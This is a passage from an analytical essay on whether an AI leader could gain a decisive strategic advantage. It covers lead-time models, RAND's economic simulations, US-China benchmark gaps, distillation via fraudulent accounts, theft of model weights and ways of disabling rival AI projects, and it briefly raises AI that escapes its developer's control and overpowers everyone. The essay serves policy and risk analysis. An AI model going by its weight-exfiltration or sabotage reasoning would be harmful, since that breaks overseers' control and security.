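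Kokotajlo started by imagining wars between countries from different years. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a 400-point lead means winning about 90% of the time. He also claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and in a dogfight against planes 30 years older, newer planes would be limited only by their ammunition. In reality, several great powers were always near the technological frontier, and they kept each other in check.

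If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as 30 years did then. This follows from the doubling formula, because when $D$ falls to a tenth, a tenth of the lead gives the same ratio. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War converts months into decades in the same way.

People often objected that a project could get so far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or hoards them. Every project can use all the published discoveries as well as its own hoard, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If having more discoveries helps a project make new ones, the leader's hoard grows faster than anyone else's.

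The leader would have to keep its hoarded technology secret and fund itself without selling it. Kokotajlo expected only slightly more leaks and spying than today, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also thought investors or a government could support a project for years, as Google's parent company had supported the unprofitable DeepMind. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but far more leaks from a whole economy than from a single company. Rivals could form a coalition against the leader, though Kokotajlo thought sharing AI research would be harder for them than organising a trade embargo.

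In his illustrative scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, and its lead narrows to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, which looks too high. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and five years is well short of the 30 his argument requires.

The historical comparison also assumes that the stronger side has already built its weapons. Germany in 1939 had its tanks and aircraft, while a project six months ahead in AI has better software but still has to turn it into something it can use against a rival.

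### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months later, Kokotajlo found an error that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. A project can be 90 ideas ahead of a rival, or it can be three years ahead, meaning that the rival needs three years to have as many ideas as the project has now. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, a lead of 90 ideas amounts to only a tenth as much time as before.

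He compared two projects that hoard all their ideas to two identical cars accelerating one after the other on the ramp to a highway. The distance between them grows, but if one entered the ramp three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead on the highway. If the leading project instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind, blowing equally on both cars, provided 90% of the front car's acceleration. The front car still gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds becomes much shorter.

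Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. Then research everywhere becomes ten times as fast. Public research gives both projects 900 ideas a year, the leader adds 100 of its own, and the rival adds 90. After a year the leader is 110 ideas ahead, but the rival gains 990 ideas a year and needs only about six weeks to gain 110.

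In the doubling formula, this means $L$ falls along with $D$. If the doubling time falls from twelve months to one and the lead falls from six months to two weeks, the leader's advantage is still only 1.4 times. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff like this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He thought one project might still be able to dominate, but his corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that the more widely progress is shared, the harder it is for anyone to dominate.

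Kokotajlo gave up only the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during such a takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common today. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might take control of a government instead of fighting one.

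With the correction, the lead argument depends heavily on how much of the relevant research the leader does itself and keeps secret. If a company's own AI systems come to do most of that research, its rivals have much less public research to draw on, and its lead in time may last while the doubling time falls. So the retraction weakens the argument least if a software explosion happens inside one company.

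Kokotajlo made a version of this point in 2025, in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if the leader's AI makes progress 100 times as fast as people do, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He equated a six-month lead at that speed with a 50-year lead in military technology. Tom Davidson, the essay's author, replied that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, and that copiers start with more clues.

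Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo meant human engineers, or AI far behind the leader's, while Davidson assumed the rival's AI would be about as smart as the leader's. Davidson then guessed that a six-month lead during an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027* would be a gap of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute. That might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. Effective compute would have to double about 20 times in six months, or once every nine days. Even so, Kokotajlo withdrew an example in which a small country was six months ahead of the United States with less than a tenth of its computing power, because he thought the United States would catch up quickly. The doubling formula assumes that the follower improves as fast as the leader did at the same stage, but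 a follower with far more chips would improve faster.

A follower that depends on copying will slow down if the leader stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this by giving the follower a speed of $a + \delta G$, where $a$ is its own progress, $G$ is the gap, and $\delta$ is how much a bigger gap helps it by giving it more to copy. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, its catch-up time is longer than the original lead by a factor of

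$$\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

where $G_0$ is the gap when the leader stops. The paper takes its figures from the AI Futures Project, which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. With a six-month lead, the factor is 2 and $u$ is about 3.9, which means that copying had provided about 80% of the follower's speed. Nobody has measured this share, which follows from the assumed times. If it is roughly right, a leader that pauses to work on safety has more time than its lead suggests. But heavy copying also makes it harder for the leader to pull away while it is still moving.

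### How many levels ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, raise a doubt like the critic's without referring to superintelligence. They imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels, and say that people who favour racing seem to expect some level to give a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below it, even those just one level down. Progress may be too continuous for that. A country with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI, so it would have to be far ahead of its rivals to dominate them.

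Their numbers are only illustrative, but the doubling formula shows how hard such a lead could be to get. If each level is one doubling, a 15-level lead is an advantage of about 33,000 times. Effective compute would take about four and a half years to grow that much at today's pace. For a six-month lead to put the leader 15 levels ahead, capability would have to double every 12 days. For a one-month lead, it would have to double every two days. Davidson's guess of 20 doublings in six months would be more than enough for a leader six months ahead. A leader with a lead of months could therefore dominate without a clean gap in capability, but only if capability rose almost all at once.

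Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader could get so far ahead. Computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it, and rivals can also steal models or sabotage data centres. They argue that an intelligence explosion, which could still open a large gap quickly, would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a government without control of its AI doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage. That risk is a good reason not to race, but it wouldn't reassure a rival much, since AI that had escaped its developer's control could still overpower everyone else.

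### RAND's model of a lasting lead

The doubling formula takes the lead as given. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, uses an economic model to work out when a lead grows by itself and when it fades. The title refers to a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. The leader could be a country or a bloc of allies.

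The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is ($\Delta x$), how widely they use it ($\Delta z$), and how much hardware they have to run it ($\Delta h$). Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so zero means they are level. ($L/D$ in the doubling formula is also a logarithm of a ratio, in base 2.) The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once its effect has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

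$$\Delta\dot{x} = \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta \min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\Delta\dot{z} = \rho\, \Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z - \tau \max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\, 0)$$

$$\Delta\dot{h} = \mu\, \Delta y + \lambda_h \Delta h$$

The $\lambda$ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative $\lambda_x$ means that the gap in quality closes as the follower copies the leader, and at −0.14 the gap would halve in about five years. A positive $\lambda_x$ means that better AI speeds up its own improvement, as in an intelligence explosion. The other terms link the gaps. Developers learn how to improve AI as it is used more widely ($\beta$), and people use better AI more widely ($\rho$). The bloc with the higher income can buy more hardware ($\mu$, with $\Delta y$ the gap in income), while a shortage of hardware limits use ($\tau$).

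When there is plenty of hardware and investment responds quickly, a lead fades only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

Suppose the gaps in quality and use are equal, and each would shrink by about 20% a year on its own. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, each gap regains half of what it loses, and the lead shrinks by about 10% a year. If they are both 0.3, the lead grows by about 10% a year, even though the follower keeps copying and there is no intelligence explosion. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

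A chip shortage slows the flywheel but doesn't necessarily help the follower. The leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, run more AI on it, and learn from doing so. If this loop is strong enough, the follower keeps falling behind because it has less to spend. Anthropic's *2028* relies on a similar loop.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with most of the parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 20% of them, the conditions favoured convergence, so the lead would eventually fade. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62%, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded. In the rest, the gap was also widening, but too slowly for the leader to dominate within 20 years. Its income was only about 30% higher on average by the end.

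The strength of the feedback determined whether a lead lasted, while the length of the head start mainly affected how large the lead became. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of 100-fold outcomes from 46% to 62% but hardly changed the share of leads that would fade.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the 100-fold cases. Nearly all the others came from the hardware loop, and only two came from the flywheel alone. Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich. This seriously weakens the model as support for the lead argument, because a follower a few months or years behind could build its own superintelligence long before then.

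The percentages also shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. The upper end of that range depends on the assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up from automated research after copying and leaks. Sytsma had no data to set $\beta$ or $\rho$. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people can deploy it reliably.

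Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. A strong response, which restricted the leader's chips and slowed its research, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Responding earlier worked better. Sytsma doesn't claim that an economic lead of any size would let a country coerce its rivals. Coercion depends on factors outside the model, such as nuclear deterrence.

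Forethought puts more weight on trade. A country with a quarter of world output probably couldn't outgrow everyone else, because the others could trade among themselves and grow faster as a group. A country or bloc with more than half could outgrow the rest, and the United States and its allies already produce that much. But they would also have to keep their technology from spreading, which Davidson thinks would take a large, coordinated effort. For example, American companies would make a lot of money by selling AI to factories in Germany, and the new robots would then be built there. The US government would have to block many of those sales and accept a smaller economy in the short run to keep the country's lead.

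## How rivals catch up, and how far behind they are

A lead can hardly compound if rivals keep copying what produced it, and so far they have copied AI advances quickly. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### Two companies in front

Most of that American lead belongs to two companies. In Epoch AI's scores up to early August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024 (Ivanov reports 16.6). At Epoch's rate, the 0.8-point gap between the two companies equals about three weeks of progress, and it is far smaller than the uncertainty in their scores.

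Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all scored between 153.9 and 154.6, roughly seven months behind. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July, scored higher than all three, at 157.3. Google had released no new flagship since February, and its Gemini 4 models came out after these scores, which therefore probably understate its position today. A company that wanted to stop every rival from reaching superintelligence would have to deal with an American competitor a few weeks behind it before dealing with Chinese rivals.

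### How far behind China is

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results and combined the scores with a method much like Epoch's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model had looked only two months behind. It scored 96% or 97% on well-known mathematics contests, close to the best American model. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can tune a model for tests it has seen, so the private test is better evidence. Epoch's index is consistent with CAISI's finding, with DeepSeek V4 Pro scoring almost the same as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

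Kimi K3 got closer. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed it between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, and so 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. That estimate used a preliminary score, but K3 is still between the same two models on Epoch's later figure. On a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, K3 was only about six weeks behind. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which scaling01 considers a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

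News reports often give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage is weak evidence of how many months behind a rival is. On Epoch's index, K3 scored 3.2% below Fable 5 but only matched American models that were about five months old. Moving the zero of Epoch's scale would also change the percentage without changing the lag in months.

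All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Lead time, as defined at the start, is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but lead time is longer if the leader has just sped up and the follower hasn't. From past trends, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, about eight and a half months after Anthropic announced it. K3's final score was nearly two points above the preliminary one, so the real date could be earlier. But Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might slip to as much as nine months behind.

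A rival can be close to the leader on average but much further behind in the abilities the leader would use against it. In a British and American test of cyberattack ability, K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI had found a similar difference on hacking challenges, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. These scores can't be converted into months behind, and Chinese companies may have put less effort into hacking. But if the leader's plan includes disabling a rival's data centres, these scores matter more than the general index.

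### Models that anyone can download

A rival without a strong laboratory of its own can stay fairly close by using open-weight models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best of these with closed models, which developers run themselves. They found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an analysis the previous October.

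Four months may be a little low. Epoch AI puts the average difference in score at 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models when it came out in April, scored lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had five months earlier.

According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), the leading open models have been Chinese since late 2024, so this is largely the gap between the US and China measured another way. American open models help Chinese developers too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US restricts chip exports but lets anyone abroad download the open models that American companies trained on those chips.

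### Models that outsiders never see

Public comparisons leave out models that companies are using only internally. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not to the final version. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later and released one of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone on 9 June. A rival that compared itself with public models that spring was therefore using a comparison up to three and a half months out of date.

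Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so release delays add to the American lead only to the extent that American companies wait longer. They probably do, because they test for safety much more thoroughly before a release, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the true gap. In July scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because it was unclear whether they could legally release them. If so, K3 seemed to catch up partly because the Americans had stopped releasing their best models. The three unreleased models in Kaplan's December charts confirm that Anthropic, at least, has had stronger systems than it sells.

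Adding one to three months to a lag of five to eight months gives a lead of roughly half a year to a year. This is a rough guess, since neither side publishes what its best internal model can do.

### Research, staff and rediscovery

A follower can learn from published research how a method works and that it succeeds, but the follower still has to get the chips and data and train the model. The best-known case is the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Google researchers described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

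Followers now publish more than leaders do. DeepSeek, for example, has published methods for shrinking the record a model stores of the text so far, which takes a lot of memory in long conversations. insufferable.dev's *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek cut this memory by a factor of about 437 between its first model and V4.1-Flash. It also says that Western companies have copied the technique without acknowledgement, though outsiders can't check this. A company with more chips can use the published methods to run more copies of its model than DeepSeek can.

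Employees who leave take knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which promising ideas failed and how to keep a huge training run from going wrong. Anthropic is the clearest example. Amodei and other senior staff left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, and in February 2024 its Claude 3 Opus matched the score GPT-4 had reached almost a year earlier. By mid-2026 Anthropic was level with OpenAI or slightly ahead. Besides this knowledge, its founders needed to raise billions of dollars for computing power. Some employees take documents too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages on Google's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China.

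A follower can also work out a method for itself, which is easier once somebody has shown that it can be done. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing how it trained them, and hid most of their reasoning from users. A little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, above OpenAI's two September models but below the full version of o1, released in December. OpenAI has said that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have worked out the method entirely by itself.

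A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones built superintelligence. It compares this to the atomic bomb, which the United States couldn't keep to itself. The comparison illustrates well how rivals can catch up through rediscovery and espionage, but the Soviet Union had four years to do so, and no one stopped it. The commentary concedes that a follower gets that time only if the leader's advantage isn't immediately decisive.

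### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends the stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its model's answers, which is cheaper than paying experts. The follower gets polished examples of skills that took the leader many experiments to produce. But it doesn't get the leader's weights, and imitation alone is unlikely to make its model better than the one it copies. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning partly to make distillation harder.

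In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, the largest distillation case on record at the time. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, and said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic sells Claude and wants tighter controls on China, so it has an interest in making distillation look important, but its figures are specific.

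Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. From about autumn 2025, Chinese labs improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index, despite having fewer chips and less data. scaling01 offers distillation as one of several explanations. Chinese companies may also have trained their models heavily on the kinds of task in that index, and catching up may be easier than leading.

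How rivals catch up matters a good deal to a leader that wants to slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, and training environments bought from American suppliers. It focuses on distillation because that may matter a lot and seems relatively fixable. A slower American frontier would slow China too if most of China's recent progress came from copying, but if most of it was homegrown, China would keep going at nearly the same speed and soon overtake the United States.

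### Stealing the weights

A rival that steals the weights of the leader's model gets the model without paying for the research or the training run behind it. The rival still needs chips to run the model and people who can keep it working, and it doesn't get whatever the leader builds next. But if AI does much of the research, the stolen model can help build its own successor, so a rival might steal one generation and train the next itself.

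The best-documented leak of model weights involved hardly any hacking. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online. Protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service is much harder than preventing a leak like that. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and defined five security levels based on which attackers each should be able to stop.

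| Level | Attackers it should stop | Roughly what they can commit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One expert, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies when the target is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

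Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and would require government help. The stricter protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 were meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes specifically targeting the company, so these protections reach about level 3 at best. *AI 2027* placed its fictional leading company at level 2 in early 2026 and had China steal its best model in early 2027. Companies have had time to improve their security since then, and have good reason to keep their progress secret.

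The lead argument works only if the leader's security is close to level 5. A government that believes superintelligence will decide who rules the world will treat the weights as a top-priority target, and it will try harder to steal them as the leader gets closer to superintelligence.

The size of modern models makes them a little harder to steal. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would fill 10 terabytes, and copying them over a one-gigabit connection would take about 22 hours. If no more than 100 gigabytes a day could leave the company's systems unnoticed, the theft would take at least 100 days. Anthropic's 2025 security measures included limits of this kind on outgoing data, but such limits don't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a few hard drives.

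### What copying cannot supply

None of these channels gives a follower the chips to run a model at the leader's scale. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. In an earlier dataset by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, the US had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025 and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. The two ratios cover different sets of machines, so they don't show that the US advantage nearly doubled.

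The largest American technology companies also plan to spend far more than Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies. Brookings, an American think tank, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres. Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

The US has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. It loosened the rules in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case, while the newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Chinese companies also smuggle chips, rent them abroad and buy domestic ones from Huawei. Even so, Ahmed's November article lists export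 controls among the main pressures on Chinese laboratories.

Suppose China stole the leading American model tomorrow and had a tenth of the chips to run it on. If the American company could run a million copies as AI researchers, China could run 100,000. In the growth model from the section on self-improving research, the speed of progress depends on effort raised to the power $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a tenth of the effort gives about a quarter of the speed. If the American company doubled its software efficiency every month, China would need four months for each doubling. If they started with equally efficient software and kept up those rates, after four months the American company would have doubled its efficiency four times and China once, leaving the American software eight times as efficient.

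The chips matter outside research too. A side that can run ten times as many copies of its AI can check ten times as much of its own software for weaknesses while also looking for them in the other side's. Parrack likewise says that more computing power lets a side run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in the economy or the military.

No single American company has a nine-to-one advantage over China. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its chips while the US might not. If five American companies shared the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project with all of China's chips. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, although a government could presumably redirect those in an emergency.

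A developer short of chips may look closer to the frontier than it is. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers on a small fixed budget will catch up with the frontier as its training runs keep growing. The answer depends on the measure. The gap in loss shrinks, which makes sense if all developers are approaching the same minimum loss, but on some other measures the frontier's lead grows forever.

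### Whether following is cheaper than leading

The policy researchers Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argued in 2025 that pushing the frontier forward costs more than following it. If they are right, a leader has to keep spending more than its rivals to stay the same distance ahead. According to an article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, racing ahead often speeds up competitors because they copy and reverse-engineer what the leader builds.

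There is good evidence that waiting saves money. If training efficiency grows threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a follower six months behind can train an equally good model with about 58% of the computing power, and it can skip experiments that the leader has already shown don't work. Cottier (2025) found in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Some companies follow on purpose. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said his strategy was "to really play a very tight second" because the models need so much capital (quoted in Trent, *The Cost of AI on the Cutting Edge*).

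A leader can respond by keeping its best models to itself, as Kokotajlo's hoarding project did. Followers then can't distil those models, and they may not learn that some new ability is possible. Followers would also save less by waiting if most efficiency gains came from the leader's secret research. Secrets would then leak mainly through theft and staff who change jobs, and a company can at least try to guard against both.

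Secrecy costs the leader revenue, however, and AI companies need customers and investors to pay for their chips. The sacrifice is smaller if AI systems are productive enough at research, because the chips that would have served customers can run those systems instead. A leader in the middle of a software explosion might therefore stop selling its best models even if it weren't trying to hold back rivals. The evidence that catching up takes few resources may be a poor guide to a software explosion, because it comes mostly from years when the leading companies sold nearly all their models within a few months of building them.

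Complete secrecy would still be hard to maintain while a competitor is a few weeks behind. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview but was selling Fable 5 two months later. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point lower. A company that withholds its best model when a rival's is nearly as good loses sales to that rival, so internal-only deployment is more plausible for a government project or a company that is already far ahead.

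## What it would take to stop a rival

Even a leader that kept all its secrets would only slow its rivals down, since they could still do their own research. To stop them, it would have to find every project that might lead to superintelligence, shut it down, and keep it shut. People who argue that a leader could do this seldom explain how. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys writers who expect one actor to dominate. In these writers' view, the winner could "forcibly stop all other AI programs" by threatening or attacking its rivals.

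The critic who replied to Amodei and Aschenbrenner in 2025 listed several unknowns that decide whether a leader could stop a rival. They include how an AI system fares against a slightly weaker one, whether a more capable superintelligence would be much better at preventing rival ones, how fast the cost of building superintelligence will fall, and whether a rival could hide a facility well enough to catch up later. The critic also mentioned the future distribution of chips and the ties between the American and Chinese economies. Which unknown matters most depends on whether the leader tries to pay its rival to stop, cut off its chips, disable its projects, or threaten it with war.

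### Paying a rival to stop

Aschenbrenner's plan ends with the United States offering China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept safety norms and a ban on building their own superintelligence. He thinks they would agree because they would know they had lost.

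The leader would have to offer more than the rival expects to gain from its own programme, and the rival would have to believe the offer. Convincing the rival is probably harder, because a rival that has shut down its AI projects can do little if the leader later breaks its promise. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia and others that they would respect its borders, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

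Economic threats have a poor record against nuclear-armed states. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed several cases on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but can do little to make it do anything it strongly opposes. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has similarly limited power to coerce Russia. Economic pressure can also hurt the country that applies it. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and the two governments agreed to a truce that autumn.

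Growth alone would take too long to stop a rival. In Sytsma's simulations, the leader needed about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as the follower, even with an intelligence explosion. A rival might settle sooner if it were sure of losing, but one that is only months from superintelligence has little reason to be sure, and would be giving up something it nearly has. The closer the rival's AI is to the leader's, the more the leader would have to pay the rival to settle.

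### Cutting off chips

A leader can cut off a rival's supply of the best chips without having better AI, because only a few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a RAND volume, the policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests how such controls might become stricter. Countries would get next-generation chips only if they kept to agreed safety standards, and suppliers could remotely switch off the chips of a country that broke those standards. Brundage wants to use these controls to enforce shared rules, but a leader could also use them to hold a rival back.

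Off-switches work only in chips that have them, so they wouldn't affect older chips or those that the rival makes for itself. An embargo also gets weaker as the cost of building superintelligence falls. Suppose the leader has $R$ times as much computing power as its rival and uses all of it to build the first superintelligence. The rival can build one when training has become $R$ times as efficient, which takes

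$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

years, where $g$ is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. With the ninefold American advantage that Parrack estimates and threefold growth, the delay is two years. With sixfold growth, it is about 15 months. Even a rival with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need only about four years in the slower case. This assumes that the rival gets the same efficiency gains, by copying them or through its own research, so secrecy would make the delay longer.

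Facilities also become easier to hide as training requires fewer chips. If superintelligence at first required 100,000 chips (an invented figure) and training efficiency tripled every year, it would require about 1,200 after four years, which would fit in one ordinary building. Brundage uses the term "dark compute" for computing power that nobody can account for. He wants inspectors to reduce it to an acceptable level, but a rival that wanted to build superintelligence in secret wouldn't let them in.

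Better AI might help the leader search for hidden facilities, but finding most of them isn't enough. If there are ten and the leader has a 95% chance of finding each, it has only a 60% chance of finding them all. To have a 95% chance of finding all ten, it would have to cut its miss rate from one in 20 to one in 200. Repeated searches would help unless they kept missing the same facilities. The critic's question about returns to scale therefore has no general answer, because the leader could easily watch a handful of enormous data centres but would find it very hard to watch dozens of small ones.

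### Disabling a rival's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state can sabotage an AI project fairly easily, with methods from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper mainly considers states that fear a rival's bid for dominance, but a leader could do the same to a follower. The leader would have to know where the rival's projects are, get access to them, and do enough damage that the rival couldn't recover before the next attack.

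The main problem for the leader is that a rival can recover from an attack. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on to expand its enrichment programme. An AI developer can recover even more easily if it keeps copies of its model weights somewhere safe, since it then loses only equipment and time. Suppose each attack sets a rival back four months and the leader can attack every six months. The rival still makes two months of progress in every six, so it advances at a third of its normal speed and reaches superintelligence later.

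The
 size of the AI advantage a leader needs depends on what the rival is defending. Suppose a rival's software has 1,000 serious flaws and the rival's AI fixes 990 of them. A slightly better attacker might need to find only one of the remaining ten, so a small advantage could be enough. But the rival can also disconnect its most important systems from outside networks or spread its work over several sites, and neither requires AI as good as the leader's. In a physical attack, the quality of either side's AI matters less than who has the weapons and who knows where the targets are.

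The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the RAND volume, thinks cyberattacks could even make states more cautious if both sides are good at them, because neither would know whether the other had already broken into the systems its own attack would depend on. He allows that one side could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while, if it alone could find every intrusion and disable the enemy's communications, but he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

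Bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state would be an act of war, and a cyberattack on the same scale could look like one. A leader that wanted to do either repeatedly would therefore need a way to deal with the threat of nuclear retaliation.

### Nuclear retaliation

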